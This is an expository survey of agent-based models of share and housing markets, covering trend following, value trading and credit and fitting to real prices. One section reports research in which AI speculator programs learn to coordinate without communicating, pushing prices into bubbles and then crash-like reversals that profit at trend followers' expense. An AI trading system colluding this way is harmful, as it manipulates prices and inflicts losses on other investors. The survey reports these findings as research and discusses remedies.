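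Volatility clusters in this simulation even though no trader changes strategy, because large price changes and heavy trading cause each other. This is an advantage over models in which traders must switch rules quickly. But Farmer and Joshi leave open whether the effect is strong enough to explain real markets. They also made the two groups equal in number so that daily returns would be almost uncorrelated, so the model does not explain that lack of correlation. Competition is unlikely to remove such patterns soon, since Farmer estimates in *Market force, ecology, and evolution* that markets take years to decades to become efficient.

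A small version of the α–β market shows how one group's trades trigger another's. Let α = 0.1 and let each group have a β of 0.5. Fast followers watch the latest price change, while slow followers watch the average change over ten steps. One large purchase raises the price from $100 to $110.

| Step | Price | Effect of value traders' next orders | Effect of fast followers' next orders | Effect of slow followers' next orders |
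|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $110.00 | −$1.00 | +$5.00 | +$0.50 |
| 1 | $114.50 | −$1.45 | +$2.25 | +$0.73 |
| 2 | $116.03 | −$1.60 | +$0.76 | +$0.80 |
| 3 | $115.99 | −$1.60 | −$0.02 | +$0.80 |
| 5 | $114.00 | −$1.40 | −$0.58 | +$0.70 |
| 9 | $109.11 | −$0.91 | −$0.56 | +$0.46 |
| 10 | $108.10 | −$0.81 | −$0.51 | −$0.10 |

By step 2, over a third of the price rise that slow followers are reacting to happened after the original purchase, mostly because fast followers were buying. Fast followers start to sell at step 3, while slow ones keep buying until the original jump leaves their window at step 10. The two groups therefore trade in opposite directions for seven steps, which is desirable. But without value traders, the same purchase would make the price rise indefinitely, eventually by about $3 a step.

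### Dealers who leave before the buyers arrive

Differences in speed can also do harm, depending on which traders are fast. In Farmer and Joshi's model, the market maker has unlimited credit and never stops trading. They consider its indifference to risk their most questionable assumption, since real market makers adjust their prices to keep their inventory as small as possible. A real market maker with a fast computer may also stop quoting prices when trading looks dangerous.

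Suppose value traders check the price only every ten steps, and fast trend followers with β = 0.6 trade in between. A sale lowers the price by $1. If market depth stays the same, the next falls are 60 cents, 36 cents and so on, and the price has dropped by about $2.50 by the time the value traders look again. If the dealers withdraw half the depth right after the first fall, β rises to 1.2. The next falls are then $1.20, $1.44 and so on, and after ten falls the price is down by about $26.

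The value traders may have been willing to buy many shares at $97, but they were not in the market when the price passed that level. The usual real-world example is the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Stability depends on whether the traders who correct the price can act before those who supply depth have left, so average speed is a poor guide to it.

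### News that spreads slowly

So far, traders have differed in when they act but not in what they know. *A Unified Theory of Underreaction, Momentum Trading, and Overreaction in Asset Markets* (Hong and Stein, 1999) models a market where news spreads slowly. Some traders, called "newswatchers", each receive some private information but do not infer from the price what others know. The price therefore moves too little at first, so trend followers, called momentum traders in the paper, can profit. If momentum traders can use only simple rules based on a single variable, they eventually push the price too far.

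If news worth $10 a share reaches one fifth of the newswatchers each day, they alone would raise the price from $100 to $110 in five equal steps. In this example, momentum traders also buy enough each day to raise the price by half of the previous day's change, and they sell what they bought five days later.

After day 3, the price is $108.50. It would be $106 without the momentum traders, so they have brought it closer to its proper level of $110. The price passes $110 on day 4, when a fifth of the newswatchers have not yet heard the news, peaks at about $118 on day 6, and falls to about $107 by day 11.

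Momentum traders who bought on day 2 paid $105 and sold at $118, while those who bought on day 6 paid $118 and sold at $107. The late buyers used the same rule as the early ones but lost money because they could not tell from the price change alone how much of the rise came from news and how much from other momentum traders. A trader who also knew how far the news had spread would have stopped buying by day 4. Better information about the cause of a price move would therefore reduce the overshoot, even if momentum traders acted just as quickly.

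### Informed traders who buy early

Some traders may push a share's price too high even when they know what it is worth. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) challenges the common presumption that informed speculators steady the price by trading against others' mistakes. If speculators know that trend followers will buy after a rise, they may profit by buying first and causing the rise themselves.

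In a simple version of this market, a share starts at $100, and good news raises its expected final payout to $110. Speculators learn the news at step 1, value traders learn it at step 2, and the share pays out at step 3. Three rules govern their trading:

- Value traders hold 1,000 extra shares for every dollar the price is below their estimate of value, and 1,000 fewer for every dollar above it. They go no further because the payout is uncertain.
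- Trend followers hold 500 extra shares for every dollar that the price rose in the previous step.
- Speculators close their positions at step 2 to avoid the uncertain payout.

| Informed speculators | Price at step 1 | Price at step 2 | Average payout at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $110 | $110 |
| One, or several acting as one | $110 | $115 | $110 |
| Many who compete | $120 | $120 | $110 |

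Without speculators, the price goes straight to its proper level. A single speculator does best by buying 10,000 shares at step 1, which raises the price to $110. Trend followers then want 5,000 shares. Value traders have heard the news by then, but they will hold a short position of 5,000 shares only if the price is $5 above value, so the speculator sells at $115 and makes $50,000.

Profits like that attract competitors, who keep buying at step 1 until both prices are $120 and selling at step 2 gains them nothing. The trend followers end up with 10,000 shares that cost $120 each and pay out $110 on average, an expected loss of $100,000. The price has risen twice as far as the news warrants. In general, it rises by the value of the news divided by 1 − k, where k is the ratio of the trend followers' demand per dollar to the value traders' (0.5 here). With k = 0.8, the same news would raise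 the price by $50.

Adding informed money makes the bubble larger in this example, and speculators can produce it without colluding. Breaking up a group that did collude would raise the peak price from $115 to $120.

However, the result depends on the timetable. If there is one more round of trading after the value traders learn the news and before the payout, competing speculators make the price $110 in all three rounds before the payout. The price then doesn't rise between the last two rounds, so trend followers hold no extra shares in the last round, and the speculators have removed the bubble. But if the trend followers respond to the total rise over two rounds, they still want shares in the last one, and the price goes back to $120. Slow trend followers are easier to exploit here because they keep buying after the price has stopped rising.

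*Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2023) extends the model of De Long and colleagues with more trading dates and an additional signal. In the extended model, depending on the conditions, the price can overreact, underreact or move in the wrong direction, and speculation can also stabilize it. De Long and colleagues therefore showed that informed speculation can widen a bubble, not that it usually does.

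### Programs that learn to follow the trend

De Long and colleagues assume the trend followers' rule, but a learning program can arrive at such a rule on its own. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein 2026) describes Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table of the payoff it expects from each action in each situation, and after every trade it moves the relevant entry toward the result. If new experience has a weight of 10%, an entry of $10 becomes $11 after a result worth $20. The program usually takes the action with the highest expected payoff but sometimes tries another, less often as training goes on.

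Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025), in *Trading against Algorithms*, put a Q-learning trader in a market with rational investors who understand how it works. Its behavior depends on a single number, Q, the estimated advantage of buying over selling. Over each short interval, with a learning rate of η,

change in Q = −ηQ + 2η × (latest return)

The program is a trend follower: it tends to buy when Q, an average of past returns that gives less weight to older ones, is positive. Its demand levels off when Q is large, as it does for the trend followers in Chiarella's model. The program follows trends even though returns in this market tend to reverse.

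The equation also matters for herding, because Q responds to the market's return regardless of what the program itself did. Two programs with the same η that see the same returns will converge on the same Q, even if they started with different values. At a learning rate of 5% a day, the difference between them halves about every 14 days. Banerjee and Szydlowski note that one could read their single large program as many programs with perfectly correlated strategies.

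Volatility rises with the program's share of wealth and with its learning rate. It is highest when Q is near zero, because even a small return then changes the program's position substantially. Yet the average investor can be better off with the program in the market. If most investors want to sell the share to offset other risks, their selling lowers the price. The program learns that buying is profitable, and its buying gets the sellers a better price. This is a good reason not to treat extra volatility as a loss in itself. But this program learns only from returns, whereas a real one would probably also use the order book or the news and might learn something different.

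### AI speculators that plan ahead

Learning programs can also take the speculators' role. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) examines what such programs do when they have private information and face trend followers. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) is based on this paper.

An earlier paper by the same three researchers used plain Q-learning, in which the program only reacts to past results. Goldstein reports that the AI speculators learned to trade less on their information than they would under competition, which raised their profits and made the market less liquid and the price less informative. They held back when the market had little noise or a lot, but not in between. With little noise, each held back because a large price move would lead the others to trade aggressively. With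 a lot of noise, they had stopped trading aggressively after some bad results, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity".

The newer paper changes both the market and the algorithm. Its market contains trend followers, arbitrageurs with limited means to correct mispricing, and a small number of informed speculators. The speculators' algorithm, which Goldstein calls "coupled Q-learning", adds a planning component so that a program can account for how its trades today will affect later trading conditions.

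Coordinating on a bubble is harder than agreeing to trade less, because each speculator is tempted to sell early. Suppose two speculators each hold 10,000 shares priced at $120, the shares are worth $110, and every 1,000 shares sold lowers the price by 50 cents. If they sell at the same time, each gets an average of $115 a share. If one sells everything first, that speculator averages $117.50 and the other $112.50. Selling first therefore earns an extra $25,000, so the plan holds only if a speculator who breaks it would lose more than that in later profits. Dou, Goldstein and Ji add that a speculator who breaks the plan is difficult to punish when no large bubble forms.

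The programs nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating. When good news arrived, they bought together and pushed the price above the new fundamental value. They then sold in what Goldstein calls a "crash-like reversal", profiting at the trend followers' expense. They sustained this coordination with a more elaborate form of the price-trigger rules from the earlier paper. After bad news they did the opposite, first pushing the price too low. Plain Q-learning did not produce this price path, so the planning component matters.

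The programs converged on this behavior when trend following was strong. Trend followers are therefore central to the problem, as in the model of De Long and colleagues. This suggests two remedies. Rules against collusion would target the speculators' coordination, which current enforcement might miss because it relies on evidence of communication or intent. Weaker trend following would remove the profit from creating a bubble, whether the speculators coordinate or compete.

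It is too early to say how often this would happen in a real market. Georgia State University's seminar announcement called the paper a "preliminary draft", and Goldstein describes both papers as work in progress. Goldstein argues that experiments on AI agents carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because the agents do not know whether they are in a laboratory. That removes one source of error, but the simulated market could still differ from a real one in ways that matter.

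The number of speculators also matters. A few programs can learn to respond to each other's trades, but Sangiorgi (2025), in *Deep Learning to Trade*, finds that when many AI traders interact, their experiments add noise and make it harder for all of them to learn. Prices then become less efficient and the market less liquid.

The scheme also needs a steady supply of trend followers. In the models of Brock and Hommes, traders abandon rules that lose money, and investors who repeatedly bought at the top would have good reason to stop following trends. New trend followers could replace them, perhaps including the language models that switch to trend following in some laboratory markets. How long the scheme could last depends on whether losses drive trend followers out faster than rising prices draw others in.

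## Housing-market models fitted to real cities

The models described so far use invented traders, with parameters chosen for illustration or to imitate the general pattern of share prices. Housing researchers can base the households in a simulated city on real ones, because censuses, surveys and mortgage records show what people earn, own and owe. They can then compare the simulated prices with what buyers paid.

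### How the Sydney model works

Glavatskiy, Prokopenko and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining herding and volatility in the cyclical price dynamics*, simulate Greater Sydney with about 200,000 households, one for every ten real ones. They cover three periods: 2006–2009, which includes the global financial crisis; 2011–2014, when prices recovered slowly; and 2016–2019, when prices peaked in 2017 and then fell. They run the simulation 1,000 times for each period, with different random draws. In each run, they let the market settle for 26 months and then track it for 30.

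Every step is a month, in which four things happen:

1. Households receive their income, pay their taxes, housing costs and other expenses, and save the rest.
2. Each household works out how much it can bid for a home.
3. Owners put each of their homes up for sale with a probability of 1%.
4. Sellers look for a buyer whose bid is above the asking price. Four in five matches end in a sale, and unsold homes stay on the market.

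Last year's price change affects the market through the bid:

desired bid = A / (L·m + c − h·Δ)

A rises with the household's income. The denominator is roughly the yearly cost of owning a home, per dollar of its price. L is the typical loan as a share of the price and m is the mortgage rate, so L·m is the interest. Running costs, c, are 4.2 cents per dollar. Δ is the change in the house price index over the past year, and the trend parameter h is the share of that change that the household subtracts from its costs as an expected gain. With h = 0 it ignores the trend, and with h = 1 it counts on last year's rise happening again. (h is not the trend strength β, which would also depend on how many households bid and how many homes are for sale.)

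The bank limits a household's bid to nine times its savings or about 6.3 times its annual income, whichever is lower. If that limit is less than 60% of what the household wants to bid, the household stays out of the market.

For 2006–2009, L is 72.5% and the fitted h is 0.45. At a mortgage rate of 8%, which is within that period's range, interest and running costs come to 10 cents per dollar. A household with A = $50,000, an income of $110,000 and savings of $80,000 would then bid $500,000 without the trend term, which makes the bid depend on price changes over the past year.

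| Price change over the past year | Cost per dollar, less expected gain | Desired bid | Actual bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | 12.25 cents | $408,000 | $408,000 |
| 0% | 10 cents | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| +5% | 7.75 cents | $645,000 | $645,000 |
| +10% | 5.5 cents | $909,000 | $698,000 (bank's limit) |
| +13% | 4.15 cents | $1,205,000 | None |

A 5% rise in prices adds $145,000 to the household's bid, and higher bids raise prices further. The bank's lending limit interrupts this loop when prices have risen by 10%. At a 13% rise, the household wants so much more than the bank will lend that it stops bidding. A fast enough rise can therefore remove buyers from the market even if nobody expects prices to fall.

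### What the fitted trend parameter explains

Nobody can observe h directly, so Glavatskiy and colleagues tried different values, took the median price path of 64 runs for each, and kept the value whose path came closest to actual prices. The last column below shows what each value implies for a household's desired bid, calculated with a mortgage rate from each period's range.

| Period | Fitted h | Mortgage rate | Cost per dollar when prices are flat | Effect of a 5% price rise on the desired bid |
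|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2009 | 0.45 | 8% | 10.0 cents | +29% |
| 2011–2014 | −0.10 | 6.5% | 8.6 cents | −6% |
| 2016–2019 | 0.65 | 5% | 7.2 cents | +82% |

Glavatskiy and colleagues interpret the negative value as caution. In their view, buyers in 2011–2014 ignored the trend or expected it to reverse, and financial conditions produced the modest growth.

In 2006–2009, simulated prices rose and fell much as real prices did, but slightly earlier. In 2011–2014, they grew steadily and did not reproduce a short dip in real prices in 2012. The 1,000 runs stayed close together in both periods. In 2016–2019, the average of the runs again followed real prices, levelling off in mid-2017 and then declining, but individual runs varied widely.

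To find the cause of this spread, the researchers replaced the 2016–2019 inputs with those of 2011–2014, one at a time. Changing population, housing stock, incomes, wealth or overseas investment made little difference. They concluded that the spread required strong trend following together with either low mortgage rates or heavy borrowing relative to income.

The bid equation helps explain why low mortgage rates matter. They reduce the cost of owning, so the same expected gain offsets a larger share of that cost. With h = 0.65, a 5% price rise increases the desired bid by 82% at 2016–2019 ownership costs, compared with 48% at 2006–2009 costs. Small random differences between runs should therefore grow faster when mortgage rates are low.

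Lowering h from 0.65 to 0.20, with nothing else changed, did not narrow the spread. This fits the conclusion poorly, because both of the proposed combinations include a high h. Perhaps 0.20 is still high enough to keep the spread wide when mortgages are this cheap, but the published tests are not enough to tell.

Glavatskiy and colleagues also treat the spread between runs as the counterpart of a large increase in the variability of Sydney's monthly prices just before the peak. But the spread measures how differently the same market could have turned out, which is not the same as how much prices fluctuated in the one history that occurred.

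Refitting h for each period is a bigger weakness. The researchers kept the other behavioral parameters the same in all three periods, but they chose h = 0.65 using prices from 2016–2019, which include the peak and the fall. The model therefore explains the 2017 turning point only after the fact. A forecaster in 2016 would have had to guess h, and the previous values, 0.45 and −0.10, would have been poor guides.

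### Forecasting a year of unseen prices

In a later paper, *The impact of social influence in Australian real-estate* (Evans, Glavatskiy and colleagues, 2020), three of the same researchers similarly write that the earlier results cannot count as true predictions. Their version divides Sydney into 38 local government areas. First-time buyers are more likely to see listings near their current home, and owners' readiness to sell depends on how many homes are for sale in their area compared with the rest of the city.

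Evans and colleagues fitted h and two new parameters to the first part of each period and held back the final year for testing. For that year they kept mortgage rates in the simulation at their last known level, as a real forecaster might.

| Prices used for fitting | Fitted h | Forecast year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2006 – June 2009 | −0.80 | July 2009 – June 2010 | Largely missed the rebound |
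| July 2011 – June 2014 | −0.11 | July 2014 – June 2015 | Underestimated the growth |
| July 2016 – December 2018 | −0.005 | 2019 | Caught the dip |

This record is mixed, and it includes no forecast of a major peak. The data used for fitting already contained both the 2017 peak and the earlier one. For the earlier peak, the best-fitting parameters did not reproduce the downturn, so the researchers kept only parameters that produced a peak. The simulated range contained 96%, 84% and 100% of actual prices over the three periods, but these figures include the months used for fitting. The forecasts end in December 2019.

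The forecasts for individual areas look better, accounting for 82–92% of the variation in prices between areas at the end of each test year. But the simulation starts from each area's own recent prices, and expensive areas tend to stay expensive, so a forecast of no change might have done nearly as well.

The fitted values of h are a more basic problem. Simulated prices peak and fall in both the original model and its successor, but for the period starting in 2006, h was 0.45 in the original and −0.80 in the successor. After a 5% price rise, a household in the original model raises its desired bid by 29%, while a household in the successor, which has a slightly different bid equation, lowers it by about 25%.

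Evans and colleagues found that many combinations of parameters produced a peak and a dip, and they suggest that mortgage rates and high debt relative to income may be responsible. If so, the turning point did not require trend following. The two versions also differ in period length and in how they measure fit, so their values of h are not strictly comparable. Even so, a parameter that changes sign when researchers revise the rest of the model is weak evidence of how buyers behaved.

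### Washington: the role of mortgage credit

A better approach is to measure buyers' response to price changes separately, before simulating the market. Axtell, Farmer and colleagues (2014) did this for 1997–2009 in *An Agent-Based Model of the Housing Market Bubble in Metropolitan Washington, D.C.* Their bid equation has the same form as Sydney's, but they estimated its trend parameter at 0.16 from 4,346 observations of recent buyers in a national household survey. If owning costs 10 cents per dollar, a 5% price rise increases the desired bid by about 9%, less than a third of the effect in the first Sydney period.

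In Axtell and colleagues' model, prices rose only about two thirds as much as they actually did, and the boom ended 18 to 24 months late. The model fits worse than the original Sydney model, but it is better evidence because the researchers did not adjust its parameters to improve the fit to prices or choose the trend parameter to produce the boom.

They then varied the credit conditions. In the main simulation, the bank's limit on the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's price) follows the loans that Washington lenders made. Freezing mortgage rates at their 1997 level made the boom somewhat smaller. Freezing the loan limit instead made it much smaller, and freezing both almost eliminated it. Geanakoplos, Axtell and colleagues (2012), in *Getting at Systemic Risk via an Agent-Based Model of the Housing Market*, had already attributed the boom and bust largely to changes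 in leverage (borrowing relative to home value) and less to interest rates.

The loan limit can matter more than the mortgage rate. If its income covers the payments, a household with $40,000 for a down payment can buy a $200,000 home when the bank lends up to 80% of the price, and a $400,000 home when it lends up to 90%. Cutting the mortgage rate from 7% to 6% raises the desired bid by only about 8%, assuming an 80% loan and running costs of 5 cents per dollar.

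Households in these experiments followed the trend as strongly as before, but there was hardly any boom when credit was frozen. Trend following of the strength found in the survey therefore amplified the effect of the credit expansion in this model but could not produce much of a boom on its own. Simulated prices were sensitive to the trend parameter, but the researchers report results only for values from 0.08 to 0.24, so it is unclear how much of the boom would have remained without any trend following.

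The model may overstate the effect of credit. Lenders may have relaxed their limits because prices were rising, in which case freezing the limits removes a consequence of the boom as well as a cause. Axtell and colleagues acknowledge that the bank's limits should respond to the market. The result also depends on the savings rate. The simulation runs for about 100 years before 1997 to reach a steady state, and if households saved moderately more during that time, they would have so much cash that the loan limit would hardly affect them. Home ownership also falls during the simulated boom, which is hard to square with the idea that easier credit lets more people buy. The economist Edward Glaeser and his colleagues, whom Axtell and colleagues cite, concluded that leverage did not play an important part in the price rise of 2000–2006.

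### The Bank of England: the role of expectations

*Macroprudential policy in an agent-based model of the UK housing market* (Baptista, Farmer and colleagues, 2016), a Bank of England working paper, adapts the Washington model to the UK. Its purpose is to study the market's long-run behavior and the effect of lending rules, not to forecast prices. The model's 10,000 households include buy-to-let investors, who buy homes to rent them out.

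Households in this model expect prices to grow at half of last year's rate, a figure the economist John Muellbauer suggested. This expectation has almost no direct effect on the size of bids. After a 10% rise in prices, an ordinary buyer's desired bid rises by less than 1%. The expectation mainly affects whether households buy or rent, and whether investors buy or sell. When Baptista and colleagues set expected growth to zero, the cycle of booms and busts almost disappeared.

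Raising investors' share of households from about 4% to 16% increased the standard deviation of quarterly price growth from 1.2% to 2.3%. The same change had no significant effect when expected growth was set to zero.

When investors were 4% of households, their motives made little difference to the volatility of price growth. At 16%, the standard deviation of price growth was 2.6% if they cared only about price gains and 1.7% if they cared only about rent. Investors who want rent can steady the market because when they buy more homes, more are available to rent, rents fall, and fewer tenants want to buy.

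Baptista and colleagues also tested a lending rule that capped mortgages at 3.5 times the borrower's income but exempted 15% of them. The standard deviation of house-price growth fell by about a tenth, from 1.21% to 1.09%. The rule covered people buying a home to live in but not investors, whose average borrowing rose by 7.7%. Carro, Hinterschweiger and Uluc (2023) got similar results from a later version of the model in *Heterogeneous effects and spillovers of macroprudential policy in an agent-based model*. They found that lending limits tend to soften the price cycle by reducing credit and leverage, and can also shift home ownership toward investors.

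Neither the UK nor the Washington experiment compares expectations and lending on equal terms, so the results do not show that expectations matter ten times as much. Switching off expectations completely is a far more drastic change than a cap with exemptions. The bank in the UK model also aims for a fixed amount of lending and raises its interest rate when it exceeds that amount, so a credit boom like Washington's cannot develop. The Washington researchers changed credit conditions but left buyers' response to the trend in place.

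Expectations and credit most likely depend on each other. Rising prices make people want to pay more, and lenders determine whether they can. The Sydney researchers reached a similar conclusion, but their evidence for trend-following is weak.

### What carries over to trading agents

The interaction between trends and borrowing probably carries over to AI trading systems. A trend-following fund that uses only its own money runs out of cash, but one that can borrow more as its holdings gain value can keep buying. The UK results about investors should also apply, at least in direction, because they depend on how much of the market belongs to people chasing price gains. The size and timing of the effects are less likely to carry over, for several reasons.

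Owners in the Sydney model list 1% of their homes each month, and homeowners in the UK model sell about once every 11 years, whereas a trading program can sell everything it holds in one afternoon. The housing cycles last for years partly because homes sell slowly, so their length doesn't indicate how long a swing among AI traders would last. Automated home buyers such as Zillow's face the same delays when they resell.

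In a share market, a value trader who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, by borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. Households that think homes are overpriced can only sell the home they own or rent instead of buying. Corrections are therefore likely to be weaker in housing than in shares that are easy to borrow.

A bank applies its lending limits when it grants a mortgage. If the home later loses value, the owner can usually stay as long as the payments continue. Lenders to trading firms apply their limits continuously. Suppose a lender lets a fund hold shares worth up to twice the fund's own money, and a fund with $10 million of its own holds $20 million in shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund has $18 million in shares and $8 million of its own, so it must sell $2 million of shares to get back to the limit. Such forced sales can speed up a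 fall in share prices, an effect these housing models do not capture.

All households in the Sydney model have the same trend parameter, h, although their incomes and savings differ. Two million real households are unlikely to respond to price trends identically, partly because only some of them remember the last crash. A shared h could be more realistic for trading programs that run on the same language model with similar instructions. Researchers could also measure the programs' h without inferring it from market prices, by showing each program a series of price histories and recording its orders. Laboratory experiments use a similar method to measure how people respond to past prices in simulated housing markets.

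## Testing the asset-market models against real prices

Unlike housing researchers, those who study shares, commodities or currencies usually have only prices, because records of who traded with whom are hard to obtain. They have to work out from those prices how strongly traders follow trends, how strongly traders act on value, and what that value is.

### Estimating both forces at once

Majewski, Ciliberti and Bouchaud (2018), in *Co-existence of Trend and Value in Financial Markets*, used real prices to test the Chiarella model, in which trend followers' demand levels off when the trend is strong. They added noise traders to the model and let fundamental value grow and fluctuate. Their data were monthly prices of seven national stock indices, seven commodities, seven countries' government bonds and six currencies against the dollar, some going back to about 1800.

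They estimated value with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that can't be observed directly. Each month, the filter predicts the next price from the recent trend and the current estimate of value, then adjusts the value estimate according to the error. With the parameters for the American index, a price 1% higher than predicted raises the estimated value by about 0.4%. A second procedure alternates between estimating the path of value and adjusting the parameters to make the observed prices more likely.

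The table shows their results converted to correction strength (α) and trend strength (β), with a time step of one month. The β values apply to weak trends.

| Asset class | α | Time for value traders alone to halve a gap | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock indices | 0.015 | 46 months | 0.38–0.61 |
| Commodities | 0.094 | 7 months | 0.28–0.67 |
| Currencies | 0.017 | 40 months | 0.25–0.48 |
| Government bonds | 0.086 | 8 months | 0.32–0.62 |

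Both forces differ clearly from zero in stocks, commodities and currencies, but neither does in bonds. A simpler check also suggests that they coexist. The recent trend alone explains only 0.1% of the variation in the next month's return. Adding mispricing raises this to 5.6% and makes the estimated effect of the trend five times as large. The two forces partly offset each other, because a price that has risen quickly is often above value. Some of this improvement is circular, however, because the estimate of value comes from the same prices.

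"Value" here means the level to which the price tends to return, which may differ from what the asset is worth. For the American index, Majewski and colleagues compared their estimate with one based on dividends. The two have diverged since the 1950s, and the dividend-based estimate implies that American shares have been heavily overpriced since the 1970s. If a price stays too high for decades, the filter's estimate of value will eventually rise toward it.

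### Why strong trends reverse

In these data, price rises tend to continue unless the trend is already very strong. The expected return for the next month is highest when the trend is about two standard deviations above normal, and it becomes negative at almost four.

One reason is that trend followers' orders level off. The other is that a very strong trend has usually moved the price far from value, which brings in value traders. Majewski and colleagues' results support the second reason. When they controlled for the gap between price and value, strong trends no longer reversed and their effect only levelled off.

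Value traders also seem to respond more than proportionally to large gaps. In a second version of the model, their effect on the price includes the cube of the gap. The table shows how much value traders move a stock index in a month under each version.

| Price above value by | Proportional response | Cubic response |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.14% | +0.08% |
| 25% | −0.33% | −0.05% |
| 50% | −0.61% | −1.35% |
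| 100% | −1.04% | −8.20% |

In the cubic version, trend followers can raise the price by at most 1.8% a month, so value traders overpower even the strongest trend once the price is about 1.55 times value. In the proportional version, this doesn't happen until the price reaches 2.7 times value. The cubic response makes sense if investors are unsure what an asset is worth, since a 10% gap could easily be their own mistake but a 100% gap probably isn't.

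### What the 2025 revision changed

The model had a flaw when value grew steadily. Trend followers treated ordinary long-run growth as a trend, and the price had to lag behind value before value traders would buy enough to keep the price growing. For the Japanese index, the equations put the price about 11% below value even when there was no news.

Kurth, Majewski and Bouchaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Excess Volatility Puzzle Through the Lens of the Chiarella Model*, corrected this by subtracting a smooth long-run growth curve from each price series, so that trend followers in the model respond only to price changes beyond that growth. This also let them estimate α and β for each series separately, whereas the earlier method needed a whole asset class.

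In the proportional version, β was below 1 for all 27 series, so none of these markets would keep swinging without new shocks. Prices were about four times as volatile as value for stock indices and commodities, six times for currencies and fourteen times for bonds. Kurth and colleagues attribute most of this excess volatility to noise traders. Trend following added little to short-term volatility but kept prices away from value for longer.

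This result weakens the case for blaming trend followers for volatile markets. But "noise" in this model covers every order that depends on neither trend nor value, so it could include forced sales or mistakes that many traders share.

### Different causes, same patterns

A model that matches the patterns of real prices is weak evidence for trend following, because simulated traders who ignore trends can produce the same patterns. Ghoulmié (2004), in *Heterogeneity and feedback in an agent-based market model*, simulates traders who all receive the same news signal each day. A trader buys if the signal is above a personal threshold, sells if it is equally far below zero, and otherwise does nothing. Each day, every trader has a small chance of resetting their threshold to the size of the latest price change. Nobody imitates anyone else, and there are no separate groups of trend followers and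 value traders.

In one run, each of the 1,500 traders has a 1.5% chance of a reset each day. If 30% of traders buy on good news, the price rises by 3%. After a calm period, many thresholds are low, so minor news triggers many orders and a large price change. Only a few traders raise their thresholds each day, so price changes stay large for a while. Once enough thresholds are high, most traders ignore ordinary news and the market becomes calm again.

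Volatility clusters last about as long as traders typically keep a threshold, which is 67 days in this run. Price volatility is about 20% a year, compared with only 1.6% for the news signal. The model produces this realistic pattern only when traders update their thresholds slowly and at different times. If nobody ever resets a threshold, the clustering disappears, and if everyone resets every day, all traders act identically and the price can only rise by 10%, fall by 10% or stay the same.

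This is still herding in the broad sense, because everyone reacts to a common signal, but weakening trend following would do nothing to stop it.

Forced sales by indebted funds are another possible cause. These sales are likely when funds have borrowed close to their limit and rare when debt is low, so markets could alternate between turbulent and calm periods as debt rises and falls. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* lists borrowing among the standard explanations of clustered volatility. Clustering in its simulations increased with leverage, but the researchers did not examine this in detail.

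Any of these causes could produce a price series that resembles the S&P 500. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how traders respond to news and past prices, and how much those traders have borrowed.

### Do the patterns survive in a large market?

In some models, the realistic patterns also depend on the number of traders. *Minimal Agent Based Model for Financial Markets I* (Alfi, Cristelli and colleagues, 2008) describes traders who recruit one another to trend following or value trading, as in Kirman's ant model. With 50 traders, the majority strategy changes too often to be realistic. With 500, long quiet spells alternate with bursts of trend following. With 5,000, the market gets stuck with one strategy. Alfi and colleagues note that Lux and Marchesi's model also loses its realistic patterns when the number of traders is very large.

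This happens for two reasons. Traders switch one at a time, so a larger crowd takes longer to change its majority. A slight individual preference also becomes decisive in a large crowd, because random differences average out. The table shows both effects, calculated with the paper's formulas. The last column assumes that traders are 0.6% more likely to be recruited to value trading than to trend following.

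| Traders | Average wait for the majority to switch, without a preference | Odds of nearly everyone following the trend, relative to nearly everyone trading on value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12,000 steps | 0.74 to 1 |
| 500 | 120,000 steps | 0.05 to 1 |
| 5,000 | 1.2 million steps | About 1 to 10 trillion |

Other models have the same problem. *Market Fluctuations* reports that in most such models, price fluctuations die out or become nearly periodic as the number of traders grows. If these models are right, about 100 large players dominate real markets, not millions of small investors. *Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model* describes a similar loss in a different type of market, where traders benefit from being in the minority.

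Some models, however, produce bubbles and crashes even with infinitely many traders. In Corcos, Eckmann and colleagues' *Imitation and contrarian behavior*, each trader asks a sample of others whether they expect prices to rise, and follows the majority unless it is too large. This rule makes the crowd overshoot, which causes the bubbles and crashes. The α–β market also produces them regardless of the number of traders, which does not appear in its equation.

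Alfi and colleagues answer that the number of active traders changes with market conditions. Speculators leave when the market is too calm to offer profits and enter when prices move a lot. In their simulations, a market that started with 50 traders and one that started with 5,000 both ended up with about 500.

The reply depends on what counts as too calm. In *Mechanisms of Self-Organization and Finite Size Effects*, the same researchers tried other thresholds for entering and leaving. When the thresholds were too low, traders kept arriving until the market was permanently calm, and when they were too high, everyone left. The researchers reject both outcomes as unrealistic, but they had chosen the successful thresholds to match the volatility of a market with 500 traders. Entry and exit can therefore preserve the patterns, but the model doesn't explain why real traders would have suitable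 thresholds.

For AI trading, the number of accounts may matter less than the number of independent decisions. Alfi and colleagues point out that traders who act together are essentially one trader. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, a million accounts whose errors have an average correlation of 0.002 are equivalent to about 500 independent traders. At a correlation of 0.02, they are equivalent to about 50. These figures are only a rough guide to the recruitment model, which is based on the number of traders who choose a strategy independently rather than on the independence of their errors.

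Still, if a few AI models make the decisions for millions of accounts, those decisions may not average out. Alfi and colleagues simulated an extreme case, a single trader who switched at random between the two strategies. With suitable parameters, even this market had local bubbles and clustered volatility. The more similarly AI models behave, the closer AI trading comes to that case.

### Why the parameters are uncertain

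Many combinations of parameters fit the same prices almost equally well. Kurth and colleagues measured this by changing the parameters slightly, rerunning the model with the same random shocks and recording how far the mispricing moved. The least influential combination would have to change roughly 300 to 30,000 times as much as the most influential one to have the same effect. For example, a large group of trend followers who respond gently is hard to distinguish from a small group who respond sharply, because when trends are weak, the effect on prices depends only on the group's size multiplied by the strength of its response.

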